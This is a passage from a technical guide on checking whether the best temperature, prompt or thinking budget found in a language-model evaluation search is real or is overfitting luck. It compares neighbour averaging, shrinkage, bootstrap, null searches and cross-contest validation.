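If accuracy changes slowly with temperature, the scores at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 measure nearly the same thing. Their average is 52% for the isolated peak and 58% for the plateau. Averaging also cuts the error they do not share, from 4.1 points to 2.4 in the running example. A team can choose the temperature with the best average over its neighbourhood instead of the best single score. Orly and colleagues' curves nearly always had a single peak, which supports this approach for temperature.

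For a grid of five temperatures and four prompts, a similar check compares the winning cell with the averages for its temperature and its prompt. Suppose the winning cell scored 60%, while its temperature averaged 51% across the four prompts, its prompt averaged 52% across the five temperatures, and the whole grid averaged 50%. If the effects of temperature and prompt simply add, the cell should score about 51 + 52 − 50 = 53%. The other 7 points are either luck or a real benefit of that combination, and on 30 problems luck is more likely.

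This reasoning fails when the same luck raises the scores of neighbouring settings. When answers are sampled, each temperature gets its own draws, so a plateau is unlikely to come from lucky answers. It could still come from the choice of problems, because a search set that happens to suit moderate temperatures will raise the scores of all of them. The extreme case is a setting that has no effect, such as a thinking budget far above what the model ever uses. At temperature 0, every such budget gives almost the same score, so the plateau provides no more evidence than a single run.

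Some real optima are also narrow. A thinking budget that is slightly too small cuts off many answers, so accuracy can jump between two adjacent budgets. Accuracy can also fall steeply with steering strength. On a coarse grid, even a broad peak may cover only one value. A narrow peak is a reason to rerun the winner and its neighbours, and perhaps some values between them, but not to discard the winner.

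Prompts have no natural neighbours, so a group of good scores among rewrites of one prompt does not form a plateau as a run of good scores at adjacent temperatures does. In Hu and Tang's runs, the variance of the difference between two rewrites of the same instruction was 0.9 to 1.2 times that between a rewrite and the original, so the rewrites were no closer to one another than to the original.

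### What each check detects and misses

| Check | What it estimates | Extra attempts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The real part of the winner's lead over the average configuration | None | Luck in the baseline or current prompt that affects every measured gain |
| Bootstrap with fewer problems | The inflation of the winner's score | None | The effect of an adaptive search |
| Probability of overfitting | How often choosing on half the problems gives a below-median configuration on the rest | None, or several full searches if the search is adaptive | Whether any configuration beats the baseline |
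| Null search | The gain that luck alone produces | 600 in the example | Luck in the mix of problems, if the null uses copies of the baseline |
| Neighbouring settings | Whether a peak is probably luck in the sampled answers | None on a grid | Luck that neighbours share |

The checks measure different things, so their results can point in different directions. If 20 configurations are all equally good, the probability of overfitting will be around 50% and the bootstrap correction will be large, but the winner is still as good a choice as any other. If one configuration is far better than the rest, it will keep most of its lead after shrinkage and the probability of overfitting will be near zero, but its score can still be several points too high because the whole search set was easy.

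Checks that split or resample the table can miss overfitting when a prompt optimizer reads failures from the search set. The prompt may contain rules for problems in every block, so it scores well on both halves of every split and looks like a stable winner. For such a search, a null distribution requires rerunning the optimizer. An audit using 128 attempts on 64 fresh problems takes less compute and is more informative.

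None of these checks measures shift loss, because every row of the table comes from the search set's source. A configuration that gains 10 points on AIME problems and nothing on physics can pass all of them. A team that searches on two contests can make each contest a block, choose the winner on one and rank it on the other. That shows whether the choice carries over between those two contests, but a third benchmark could still give a different result. It also leaves half as many problems for choosing the winner.
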